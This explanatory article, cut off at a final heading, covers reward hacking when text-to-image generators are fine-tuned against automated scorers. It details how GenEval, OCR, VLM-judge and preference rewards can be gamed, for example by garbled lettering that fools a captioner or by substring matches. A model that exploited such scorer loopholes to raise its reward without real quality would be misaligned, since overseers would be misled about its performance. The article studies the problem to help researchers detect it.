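# Reward hacking in text-to-image reinforcement learning: training against GenEval, DPG-Bench, text-recognition scores and vision-language judges

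## What it means for an image generator to game its score

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train a base model on a very large set of captioned images, and many then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, the generator makes pictures, an automated scorer rates each picture together with its prompt, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The score substitutes for human judgement because people are too slow and expensive to rate every image in a training run. Reward hacking occurs when the score keeps rising while the pictures get no better or get worse.

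### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and turn it into an image over a few dozen steps. To train a flow-matching model, developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, $t$ and the prompt, and predicts the direction from image to noise, $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate an image, the model starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly computes the direction and moves a short way against it until $t$ reaches zero. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow-matching models as versions of one framework. The difference that matters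 for reinforcement learning is that a diffusion model usually adds a little fresh noise at every step, while a flow-matching model normally adds none, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. At each step, the model receives the prompt, the step number and the half-finished image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer rates the finished image.

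This solved a mathematical problem. Policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of whatever earned reward, need to know how probable an output was, and nobody can compute that exactly for a finished picture from a diffusion model. A single step is easier: it is a draw from a bell curve whose centre and width the model supplies. Writing $c$ for the prompt and $r$ for the score, the update becomes

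$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

Training runs the generation process, scores the finished picture, and adjusts the probability of every step in that run according to the score. The same score is used for all of the steps (fifty in the experiments of Black and colleagues), so it doesn't show which step produced a flaw such as an extra leg.

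### From 2023 to the present

The sequential view is older than diffusion models, and Black and colleagues trace it to 2015 work by Philip Bachman and Doina Precup. They credit Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee with a policy-gradient method for diffusion models in early 2023. Fan and Lee rewarded samples only for resembling the training data. Black and colleagues instead rewarded qualities a user might want, as did DPOK, a method developed at about the same time. Black and colleagues used rewards that included the size of the compressed image file, the score from a small model that predicts aesthetic ratings, and the similarity between the prompt and a caption of the image written by the vision-language model LLaVA.

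These experiments are now dated. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model, and the prompts were mostly about animals. Black and colleagues also chose not to study over-optimisation and left that problem to others. They selected by hand the last saved version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) from language models to flow-matching models. GRPO rewards each picture by comparing it with others made from the same prompt, so the pictures need to vary, but a deterministic generator varies them only through its starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the deterministic path with a random one that has the same distribution of half-finished pictures at every value of $t$. They also cut the steps from 40 to 10 during training, so data collection took much less computation,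 and went back to 40 for use. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. Its accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%.

Newer methods often treat the finished picture as a single action instead of accounting for each step that produced it. They apply the ordinary training loss to the model's own pictures and weight each picture by its score. Passaro and colleagues cite reports of training up to about fifty times faster than with the step-by-step methods, though Black and colleagues had tried a similar one-step scheme in 2023 and found it clearly weaker than their own method. The change has limited bearing on reward hacking, because the scorer rates only the finished picture in either case.

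This kind of training can produce pictures that people prefer. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model FLUX.2-dev against a combination of scores and entered it in Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for one of two images without knowing which model made which. The trained model was rated 69 points higher than its base model.

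### Scorers, and the missing answer key

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scorers in use into three families. Rule-based checks apply a fixed test to what a perception model extracts from the image, such as the number of objects an object detector finds or the string a text recogniser outputs. Preference models, such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, are trained on human choices between images to predict which image people would prefer. Vision-language judges, which take both images and text as input, grade an image or answer questions about it, as in DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts.

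A short piece of code can check whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a program passes its tests. A picture is harder to check because, as Hong and colleagues point out, its quality depends on several things at once, including whether it matches the prompt, looks real and is pleasing, and no reference answer exists for any of them.

Liu and colleagues call the GenEval and text-recognition scores "verifiable", which is partly fair. A prompt for four giraffes specifies a correct count, but the scorer relies on a neural network's output to determine how many giraffes are in the image, and that network can be wrong in ways that an equality test between two numbers cannot. The scores also cover only a small part of what the person asking for the picture wants.

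Even the part that people can check by eye takes work to check by machine. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, built a benchmark entirely from requirements of this sort, counting among them, and left style out. Their automated grader still has to break each prompt into separate questions, and for most of the hard ones it draws guide lines on the image to ground its answer. (The best image generator they tested, Nano Banana Pro, reached a strict score of 23.9 out of 100, so scores near the ceiling on GenEval are no sign that composition is a solved problem.)

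*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that answer-checkers for mathematics ignore how a model reached its answer, so a lucky guess and a valid derivation earn the same score. The survey describes every scorer as a lossy compression of what people want, because many different outputs can receive the same score. The loss is larger for images than for mathematics, because any one test leaves so much of a picture unmeasured.

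### Proxy reward and reward hacking

A proxy reward is the score that training maximises as a substitute for human judgement. Hong and colleagues use the definition of reward hacking from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to worse performance on the true objective.

The formal version is about pairs of rewards. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy and true reward that a generator $\pi$ earns. The pair is hackable if two generators $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

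$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no harm can follow, since a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone outscores one that cleans the two other rooms. Omissions are safe when everything left out matters less, taken together, than any single thing left in. An image scorer that checks the number of objects and leaves out realism, lighting and anatomy is nowhere near that condition.

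Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the full range of possible behaviours, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank everything alike or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that this definition is too strict to be useful, because if practically every proxy is hackable, the label cannot distinguish a training run that went wrong from one that went well. The paper instead ties the definition to a base policy, which for images is the base model. A scorer counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's own outputs, and hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start.

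Their definition has a clear threshold, and it excludes cases such as rewarding the opposite of what one wants. It is also lenient, since a run in which quality rises and then loses half its gain does not count as hacking if the model still ends above the base model. People who train image generators tend to use the term more loosely, for any stretch of training in which the proxy reward rises while what it stands for stagnates or falls. "Over-optimisation" is another name for this.

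*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the proxy reward and a held-out score, which was not used in training, rose together at first, but then the held-out score stalled or fell. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev against a preference model alone, the reward kept rising while actual image quality levelled off and then dropped. One of the two preference models they tried this with had been trained on about five million human votes, so a large amount of human preference data does not remove the problem.

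### The giraffe generator

A generator could be trained with a reward that depends only on how many giraffes an object detector counts in its picture. If the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes", a count of four earns the full reward.

At first the base model often produces three giraffes, or five in a tangle. Training favours the images with four, and anyone looking at the results would agree that they have improved. Once most pictures contain four giraffes, the remaining differences in reward come from how reliably the detector finds them. Giraffes that stand side-on, well apart, on bare ground are easy to detect, so that layout gets full marks slightly more often than a herd among trees and becomes the usual one. Now suppose that the detector also counts a neck and head with no body as a giraffe. The reward doesn't penalise such a picture, so if incomplete giraffes are easier to fit into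 the frame, training will produce more of them as the score approaches 100%.

Training only makes some pictures more probable than others. The generator has no concept of the scorer and does not intend to deceive it.

Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a given number of animals, and based the reward on LLaVA's description of the picture. The generator began to write the number into the image. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The garbled lettering misled LLaVA about the count, and was evidently easier to produce than the right number of turtles.

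### Three things that resemble reward hacking

Scorers make mistakes even when the generator hasn't been trained against them. If one of four giraffes stands behind another, the detector may count three. *Echo-4o* (2025) documents this kind of miscount in GenEval, along with correct pictures of a green hotdog that the detector rejects because hotdogs are rarely green. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering a generator without retraining it, includes an audit of 227 of its images that GenEval had failed. The language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct, though that count depends on the model's own accuracy. Because the audit covered only failures, it gives no estimate of how often GenEval passes a bad image.

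Scoring errors are most dangerous for reward hacking when they reward bad pictures. Errors that withhold reward from good pictures can also affect training, by pushing the generator away from overlapping animals or green hotdogs. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval and DPG-Bench often give high scores to distorted images that people rate low. Such an error becomes reward hacking when training makes it more frequent. For example, one preference model described in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* tended to score images higher if they contained people, and the generator trained on it began adding people to scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any.

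Overfitting to a benchmark's prompts differs from exploiting errors in the scorer, because it can happen even when the scorer works perfectly. A generator trained on "a photo of four giraffes" can get that prompt right and still fail on five zebras. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) identifies about 7,000 training pairs in BLIP3o-60k, a popular fine-tuning set, that nearly duplicate GenEval's prompt templates. A model scored 84.95 on GenEval after fine-tuning on the whole set, and 80.88 after fine-tuning without those pairs. The fine-tuning was supervised and used no reward. Training on prompts like GenEval's is common enough that the paper on *i1* (2026), an open image generator, reports the model's GenEval result only for completeness.

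Researchers can test for memorisation by using new prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from their training set, including versions with the objects in a different order. They also trained on 60 classes of object and tested on 20 others, where accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. When they trained the model to produce two to four objects, its accuracy at producing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Memorised prompts cannot explain these gains, but a weakness in the detector might explain part of them, because the researchers also used GenEval's method to score the new objects.

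Finally, two goals can conflict even when every score is accurate. Hu and colleagues found that coding models such as GPT-6 Astra followed their prompts better than dedicated image generators did, but produced less attractive images. This is a trade-off rather than reward hacking, and a user can decide which quality matters more. The two are sometimes harder to distinguish. Some generators produce gigantic lettering when text recognition supplies the reward, and Wang and colleagues count this as reward hacking. Large letters might be acceptable on a road sign, but they spoil a street scene when they appear on a shop window in the background.

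Two goals genuinely conflict only if getting more of one means giving up some of the other. In *ReNFT* (2026), much of the variety lost during continued training on GenEval added almost nothing to the reward. The training cut the variety among pictures made from the same prompt by more than half. A repair procedure then gave up roughly 1% of the reward and gained 55 to 59% in variety over the models trained in the usual way, though the repaired models still produced less varied pictures than the base model.

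## How GenEval, DPG-Bench, text-recognition and judge scores are computed

A short program computes each commonly used score by running one or more neural networks. Many of the score's errors come from specific lines in that program, such as a confidence threshold or a rule about extra letters, so people who plan to train against the score can predict some of its errors before generating any images.

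### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 prompts, made by filling six templates with random words. 80 prompts name a single object, 99 name two, 80 ask for a given number of objects, 94 for an object in a given colour, 100 for two objects in a given relative position, and 100 for two objects with a colour each. The object names are the 80 classes of MS COCO, a large set of labelled photographs, and no prompt asks for more than four of an object.

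The generator makes four images for each prompt. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO photographs, then draws a box around each object it finds, traces the object's outline, and assigns a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. For most prompts, the program keeps every detection with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts, the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tended to report extra, doubtful boxes when an image held several objects of the same kind.

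Because the confidence threshold is higher for counting prompts, the program counts a vague shape detected at 0.4 as a giraffe if the prompt asks for a giraffe and a bench, but not if it asks for four giraffes. An image with four clear giraffes and a fifth detected at 0.8 also passes a prompt for four giraffes. Outside the counting category, the program sets no upper limit on the number of objects. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of "a photo of a book and a laptop", which an image of three books and two laptops satisfies.

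To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box, paints everything outside the object's outline grey, and passes the result to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. CLIP compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of ten colours, and the program picks the colour in the closest phrase. It has to pick one of the ten even if the bicycle is turquoise. The result can also be wrong for objects with holes, because the outline may include the background that shows through them.

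For position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. With $x$ for the horizontal position of a centre and $w$ for the width of a box, object B counts as right of object A if

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

so two boxes that are each 200 pixels wide need centres more than 40 pixels apart. The vertical test uses heights in the same way. Neither test measures depth. In most photographs, things farther away on the ground appear higher up, so a dog standing behind a bench can pass as a dog above it.

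GenEval scores an image 1 if every requested element is right and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three scores 0, as does an image with none. The overall score is the average of the six category averages, so each category has equal weight even though the categories have different numbers of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues found that a model's overall score moved by 0.01 to 0.02 when only the random seeds changed, so a gap of 0.01 between two models means little.

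The score does not measure realism, although the researchers had people rate how realistic each object looked on a scale from one to three. A five-legged giraffe passes if the detector is confident enough that it is a giraffe. The program also recognises only the objects on its class list, so it can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands, as Ghosh and colleagues note. Lighting and background affect the score only when they interfere with detection. The detector was trained on photographs and has trouble with drawings, so the score favours a photographic style.

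GenEval is still in regular use. The best open model that Ghosh and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 0.61. *RAISE* (2026), which revises images without retraining the generator, scored 0.94.

### Partial credit for counts

GRPO compares images in groups, and Liu and colleagues recommend groups of 24 in the documentation for their public Flow-GRPO code. If a weak generator draws the wrong number of giraffes in all 24 images, the benchmark's rule gives each one a score of 0, and the generator gets no training signal from the group because the scores are all the same.

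The counting reward in Flow-GRPO gives partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three or five now earns 0.75, and an image with two earns 0.5. Training can therefore move the generator from two giraffes towards three before it has produced a correct image. As written, the formula gives a negative reward for nine or more giraffes.

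The penalty for a miscount depends on how many objects the prompt requests. Drawing one giraffe instead of two loses half the reward, and drawing three instead of four loses a quarter, but the benchmark scores both as failures.

Flow-GRPO also gives partial credit on prompts about colour and position, with part of the reward for the right objects and the rest for the right colour or place. yifan123's *reward-server*, which supplies GenEval scores during this training, prints the partial-credit score alongside the strict reward. In its sample output, one image from the category with two coloured objects has a score of 0.75 and a strict reward of 0.

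A training curve and a benchmark result can therefore differ widely even when both use the same detector. A generator that always drew three giraffes for "a photo of four giraffes" would score 0.75 on the training reward and 0 on the benchmark. Readers of a "GenEval reward" chart need to know which of the two it shows. Partial credit makes learning easier but does not change what the detector misses.

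### The OCR reward

For requested lettering, Flow-GRPO has a text recogniser read the image and then compares two strings:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

$N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the requested text. $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the recognised text into the requested text. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads "COFFEE" and the recogniser returns "COFFEF", one substitution is needed, so the reward is $1 - 1/6$, or about 0.83, the same as for one missing letter.

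The public code adds several rules that the formula doesn't show. It takes the target from the first pair of double quotation marks in the prompt, so if a prompt quotes text for two signs, it checks only the first. It reads the image with PaddleOCR, set to English with the classifier for rotated text switched off. It accepts any text that PaddleOCR returns with a confidence above zero, joins the pieces into one string, deletes the spaces and converts everything to lower case. If the target appears anywhere in that string, the image gets full marks. Otherwise, the code computes the edit distance between the target and the whole string.

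For a requested "COFFEE", these rules give the following rewards:

| Text the recogniser returns | Edits charged | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cof fee | 0 | 1.00 |
| COFFEE COFFEE SHOP | 0 | 1.00 |
| COFFEF | 1 | 0.83 |
| COFFEF SHOP | 5 | 0.17 |
| no text | 6 | 0.00 |

Extra text lowers the score sharply if the target word is misspelled, but has no effect if the word is spelled correctly. Adding "SHOP" to an image that reads "COFFEE" leaves the score unchanged, while adding it to one that reads "COFFEF" lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.17. Because the code looks for the target anywhere in the recognised string, short words can also match inside longer ones, so a sign that should read "TEA" gets full marks if it reads "STEAM". The code joins the pieces of text before searching, so "COF" on one wall and "FEE" on another can also get a perfect score if the recogniser returns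 them in that order.

verl-omni, a newer training library with code under ByteDance's copyright, keeps the rules on spaces, case and surplus text but reads the text differently. Its *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026) sends the image to a vision-language model and asks for a transcription, and its training guide, *FlowGRPO Trainer* (2026), uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. By default the model samples its words with some randomness, so the same image can get different scores on two readings. A comment in the code describes a one-character penalty when the model invents many extra characters, but the line beneath it only stops the score from falling below zero.

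With either reader, the reward doesn't measure the size, typeface or position of the letters, or anything else in the picture. If the prompt asks for a rainy street with "COFFEE" on a café window, an image of that word in black on a blank white page would get a perfect score.

### Lists of questions: TIFA and DPG-Bench

GenEval can check only prompts that fit its templates. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scores free-form prompts by turning each one into a list of questions about the image. The language model GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each, one whose right answer is "yes" and one whose right answer is the element itself. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" gives "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another language model, UnifiedQA, then answers every question from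 the prompt alone, and the program discards questions on which the two models disagree.

Next, a model that answers questions about images looks at the picture. If $A_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ the model's answer, the score is the share it gets right:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{A}_i = A_i\big]$$

"A photo of four giraffes" has three elements (photo, four, giraffes) and so six questions, if all of them survive the filter. A picture with three giraffes should fail the two about number and score 0.67. The list of choices can hide an error, because the recommended answering model, mPLUG-large, writes a free answer and the program then selects the listed choice closest in meaning. For the picture of dogs, the program would have to replace an answer of "six" with a number from 1 to 4.

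TIFA treats its questions as independent, but the models that answer them can contradict themselves. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes models that deny there is a motorcycle in an image and then confirm that the motorcycle is blue. In its method, a language model breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, such as "there is a motorcycle" and "the motorcycle is blue", turns each into a yes-or-no question, and records which questions depend on which. If the answer about the motorcycle is no, the program skips the question about its colour, so a contradictory "yes" adds nothing to the score.

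DPG-Bench applies this scheme to long prompts. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ELLA*, had GPT-4 expand existing short prompts and lists of objects into 1,065 detailed descriptions, which people then checked. The average prompt has 67 words and about 21 nouns. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and the dependencies between them. The generator makes four images per prompt, and mPLUG-large answers the questions. A prompt's score is the mean over its questions, and the benchmark score is the mean over all prompts. Papers usually report the benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 100.

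Skipped questions appear to count as zero, judging by the results in *ELLA*. Its category scores average all the questions of one kind, while its overall score follows the dependency rule, and every model's overall score is lower than any of its category scores. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, has category scores between 74.9 and 80.7 but an overall score of 68.1.

Some mistakes therefore lower the score far more than others. Hu and colleagues illustrate a prompt for an oil painting of a raccoon in a black suit, with a top hat, a cane and a misty landscape behind it. If the generator paints a fox instead, it fails the question about the raccoon and every question that depends on it, including those about the suit and the hat. If it leaves out only the mist, it fails perhaps one question out of fifteen or twenty. Because the list of questions is long, an image can get something plainly wrong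 and still score above 90.

The questions restate the prompt, so the right answer is nearly always "yes", and an answering model that agrees too readily will inflate the score. TIFA reduces this risk by including "how many" and "what kind" questions. Objects that the prompt didn't request don't lower the score unless they confuse the answering model. The questions also don't cover whether the raccoon has the right number of paws.

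Splitting the prompt into separate questions can also lose its meaning. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) tried the method of Cho and colleagues on a prompt in which someone talks happily on the phone while another person sits angrily. The method produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" A picture with the two moods swapped could get a "yes" to both.

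### VQAScore

Lin and colleagues went the other way and asked a single question about the whole prompt. They insert the prompt $c$ into a fixed template, 'Does this figure show "…"? Please answer yes or no', and record how probable the model finds the answer "Yes" for image $x$:

$$\text{VQAScore}(x, c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x,\, q(c))$$

where $q(c)$ is the completed question. Because the score is a probability, two images that would both get a plain "yes" can still differ, say 0.81 against 0.93. That is convenient for GRPO, which can learn from a small gap as well as from a large one.

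The score also depends on which model is used, which the formula doesn't show. In LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question in the input, and each part of the input can draw only on what precedes it, so the model encodes the image the same way whatever the question is. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can influence how the model processes the image, and found that it gave better scores.

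VQAScore measures the model's confidence that the image shows what the prompt describes, not the fraction of the prompt that the image satisfies. For "a photo of four giraffes", a score of 0.75 could come from an image with three giraffes or from a correct image in which one giraffe is half hidden, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Beauty and realism affect the score only when a defect lowers the model's confidence in the match.

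### Direct ratings

A judge can also grade the image directly. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such judge, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 236,000 examples of human and machine judgements on images and videos. Its training data for numerical ratings of generated images come from a dataset in which at least three annotators graded each picture from 1 to 5, and the target is their average grade. The model learns to write the grade as text, using the standard language-model loss on its answer only.

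UnifiedReward can also compare two images and pick the better one. Wang and colleagues use both its ratings and its comparisons to select training examples. They generate several images for one prompt, group them into pairs, and use UnifiedReward to pick a winner from each pair. UnifiedReward then rates all the images, and the highest-rated winner and lowest-rated loser become the preferred and rejected images in one training example. GRPO needs a number for every image, so it uses the ratings.

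The code in *unifiedreward scorer* turns a judge's written grade into a reward. It gives the judge the caption and the image and asks it to consider both how well they match and how good the image looks, including clarity, colour and aesthetic appeal. The judge must write a grade from 1 to 5 after the words "Final Score:". The program searches the reply for those words and divides the number by five. If the reply is formatted so that the program can't find a grade, the image gets 0, which is less than the 0.2 it would get for the lowest grade.

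A single grade for both accuracy and visual quality can hide mistakes. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an attractive picture of three and a dull picture of four may both get a grade of 4, so training doesn't favor the correct one. Grades also bunch together. When most of the 24 images in a group get the same grade, the few exceptions determine what the generator learns from that prompt.

Later versions have the judge produce more than a single score. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.unified_reward* reads scores on several axes from the judge's reply, then combines them into one number for training. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that reasons step by step before it gives a verdict. The paper reports that training the judge to reason this way made it more accurate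 even when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The generator receives only the grade, though the written reasoning helps people see why an image got it.

### Preference models

HPS, PickScore and ImageReward use smaller networks and a different kind of training data. Lin and colleagues describe HPSv2 and PickScore as fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and ImageReward as a fine-tuned version of BLIP, a related model. A typical training example has one prompt, two images, and a record of which image people preferred. The HPS dataset contains about 700,000 of these preferences.

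The model gives each image a score $s(c, x)$ for the prompt $c$. In the CLIP-based models, this is the similarity between a list of numbers that represents the prompt and another that represents the image, multiplied by a constant. Training then adjusts the network so that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice:

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(c,x_1) - s(c,x_2))}}$$

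Equal scores predict that people will choose each image half the time. A lead of 1 point predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring image about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points about 95%.

This formula uses only the gap between scores. If the model added ten points to the score of every image for one prompt, its predictions would stay the same. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a castle image that scores higher than a giraffe image isn't necessarily the better picture. GRPO avoids part of this problem because it compares images only within a prompt.

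The votes do not record why people chose as they did, so models trained on them combine aesthetics, realism and fidelity to the prompt in one number, as Ghosh and colleagues point out when they contrast such models with their own. If people often preferred images with warm light, the model can learn to reward warm light regardless of the prompt.

These models also appear to make little use of word order. Lin and colleagues tested them on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a scorer must match them correctly in every comparison. Random guessing succeeds on 16.7% of items and people on 85.5%. ImageReward succeeded on 12.8%, PickScore on 6.8% and HPSv2 on 4.0%. These scores may be below chance because a scorer that favours one image whatever the caption always fails the item.

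Resolution also limits what PickScore can detect. The CLIP network it builds on takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the program has to shrink a 1,024 by 1,024 picture to about a fifth of its width. A hand 60 pixels across shrinks to about 13 pixels, and a sixth finger can vanish.

### Combining scores

Every scorer leaves something out, so people often train on several at once. The Flow-GRPO code by Liu and colleagues accepts a list of scorers and computes a weighted sum of their scores. Their example gives PickScore a weight of 0.5, the OCR reward 0.2 and an aesthetic score 0.3.

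In a weighted sum, a gain in one score can offset a loss in another. With these weights, correcting the last wrong letter in "COFFEE" adds $0.2 \times 0.17$, or about 0.03, to the total. A rise of 0.07 in the PickScore term adds the same amount, so a misspelled picture with slightly more pleasing light can score as high as the correct one. The scores also need comparable ranges for the weights to reflect each scorer's influence, because a scorer whose results vary widely within a group can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

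The table sets out the inputs, output and main blind spots of each scorer.

| Scorer | Inputs | Output | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, benchmark | Image; list of objects, counts, colours and positions from a template | 0 or 1 per image | Realism, anatomy, depth, style; surplus objects except in counting prompts |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO reward | Same | Partial credit, up to 1 | Same; a count that is one too high earns as much as one too low |
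| OCR reward | Image; quoted text from the prompt | 0 to 1 | Size, place and typeface of letters; capitals and spaces; extra text beside a correct word; the rest of the scene |
| TIFA | Image; questions with answer choices | Share correct, 0 to 1 | Anything the prompt leaves out; answers missing from the list of choices |
| DPG-Bench | Image; yes-or-no questions with dependencies | Mean score, 0 to 100 | Unrequested objects, deformities; relations lost when the prompt is split |
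| VQAScore | Image; whole prompt inside one question | Probability, 0 to 1 | Which part of the prompt failed; most of visual quality |
| UnifiedReward | Image; prompt; grading instructions | Grade from 1 to 5, divided by 5; 0 if unreadable | Whether fidelity or appearance earned the grade; differences between images with equal grades |
| HPS, PickScore, ImageReward | Image; prompt | A number that has meaning only relative to other images of the same prompt | Reasons for the preference; word order; in PickScore, fine detail lost when the image shrinks |

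## Testing a scorer against people before training on it

A scorer's code shows what kinds of mistake it can make, but people have to look at the images to learn how often it makes them. The usual test is to generate a few hundred images, ask people whether each one matches its prompt, run the scorer on the same images, and compare its results with their answers.

Two error rates matter. Let $h$ be the share of images that people call correct, $m$ the share of those correct images that the scorer fails, and $f$ the share of wrong images that it passes. The average score is then

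$$s = h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

A scorer's average can match people's exactly even if it misjudges many images, because correct images that it fails lower the average and incorrect images that it passes raise it. These errors matter in training because GRPO rewards each image individually.

### The GenEval audit

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on GenEval with eight generators from 2022 to 2025. Each generator made one image for each of the 553 prompts. Six also made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts, because their developers had trained them with such rewriting in mind. Three annotators judged each image, giving 23,226 judgements in total, and the majority decided the result. Annotators answered a separate question about whether the objects were well formed, so that they would not fail a picture of two dogs because one had two faces. All three annotators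 agreed on 85.1% of the images.

These are the results for the original prompts, in percent. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Generator | GenEval score | Correct according to people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | +5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | +7.4 |
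| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | +10.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | +8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +17.7 |

Kamath and colleagues use the term benchmark drift for this decline in agreement between a fixed scoring program and people as the images change. GenEval also ranks the generators incorrectly, placing Gemini third when people rank it first. With rewritten prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table, so GenEval could barely distinguish them.

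For Gemini, $s = 0.754$ and $h = 0.931$, so by the formula above, GenEval must have failed at least 19% of the correct images, even if it never passed a wrong one. It failed 24.6% of all Gemini's images, and images that people called correct account for at least 17.7 of those percentage points. So at least seven in ten of the failures were mistakes. If someone trained Gemini on this score, most of the penalties would fall on correct images.

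### Why an older detector fails on newer pictures

GenEval's object detector was trained on MS COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 0.91 confidence, but it labelled BAGEL's table a bench, so the image failed. For "toothbrush above a bus", it labelled BAGEL's toothbrush a bird. Kamath and colleagues think the surroundings caused this error, because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and in people's hands, while birds appear in the sky.

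A detector learns such associations because they help it with ordinary photographs. Newer generators learn from much larger collections, which include synthetic images, and the pictures they generate look less and less like those in COCO.

The gap could have grown without any rise in the detector's error rates. Suppose that GenEval has always failed 20% of correct images and passed 20% of wrong ones. A weak generator makes many wrong images, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel. A strong generator makes few, so nearly all the errors are correct images that GenEval fails. These constant rates would give a gap of −3 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and +17 for Gemini, close to what the audit found. They also fit Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev to within a point, but overstate the gap for the other four generators. Ghosh and colleagues found in 2023 that GenEval agreed with people on 83%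 of images, so its error rates were already about that size when it was introduced. Image-level agreement figures for each generator would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, as a generator improves, a larger share of the images GenEval fails are actually correct.

### What a GenEval score of 0.95 can mean

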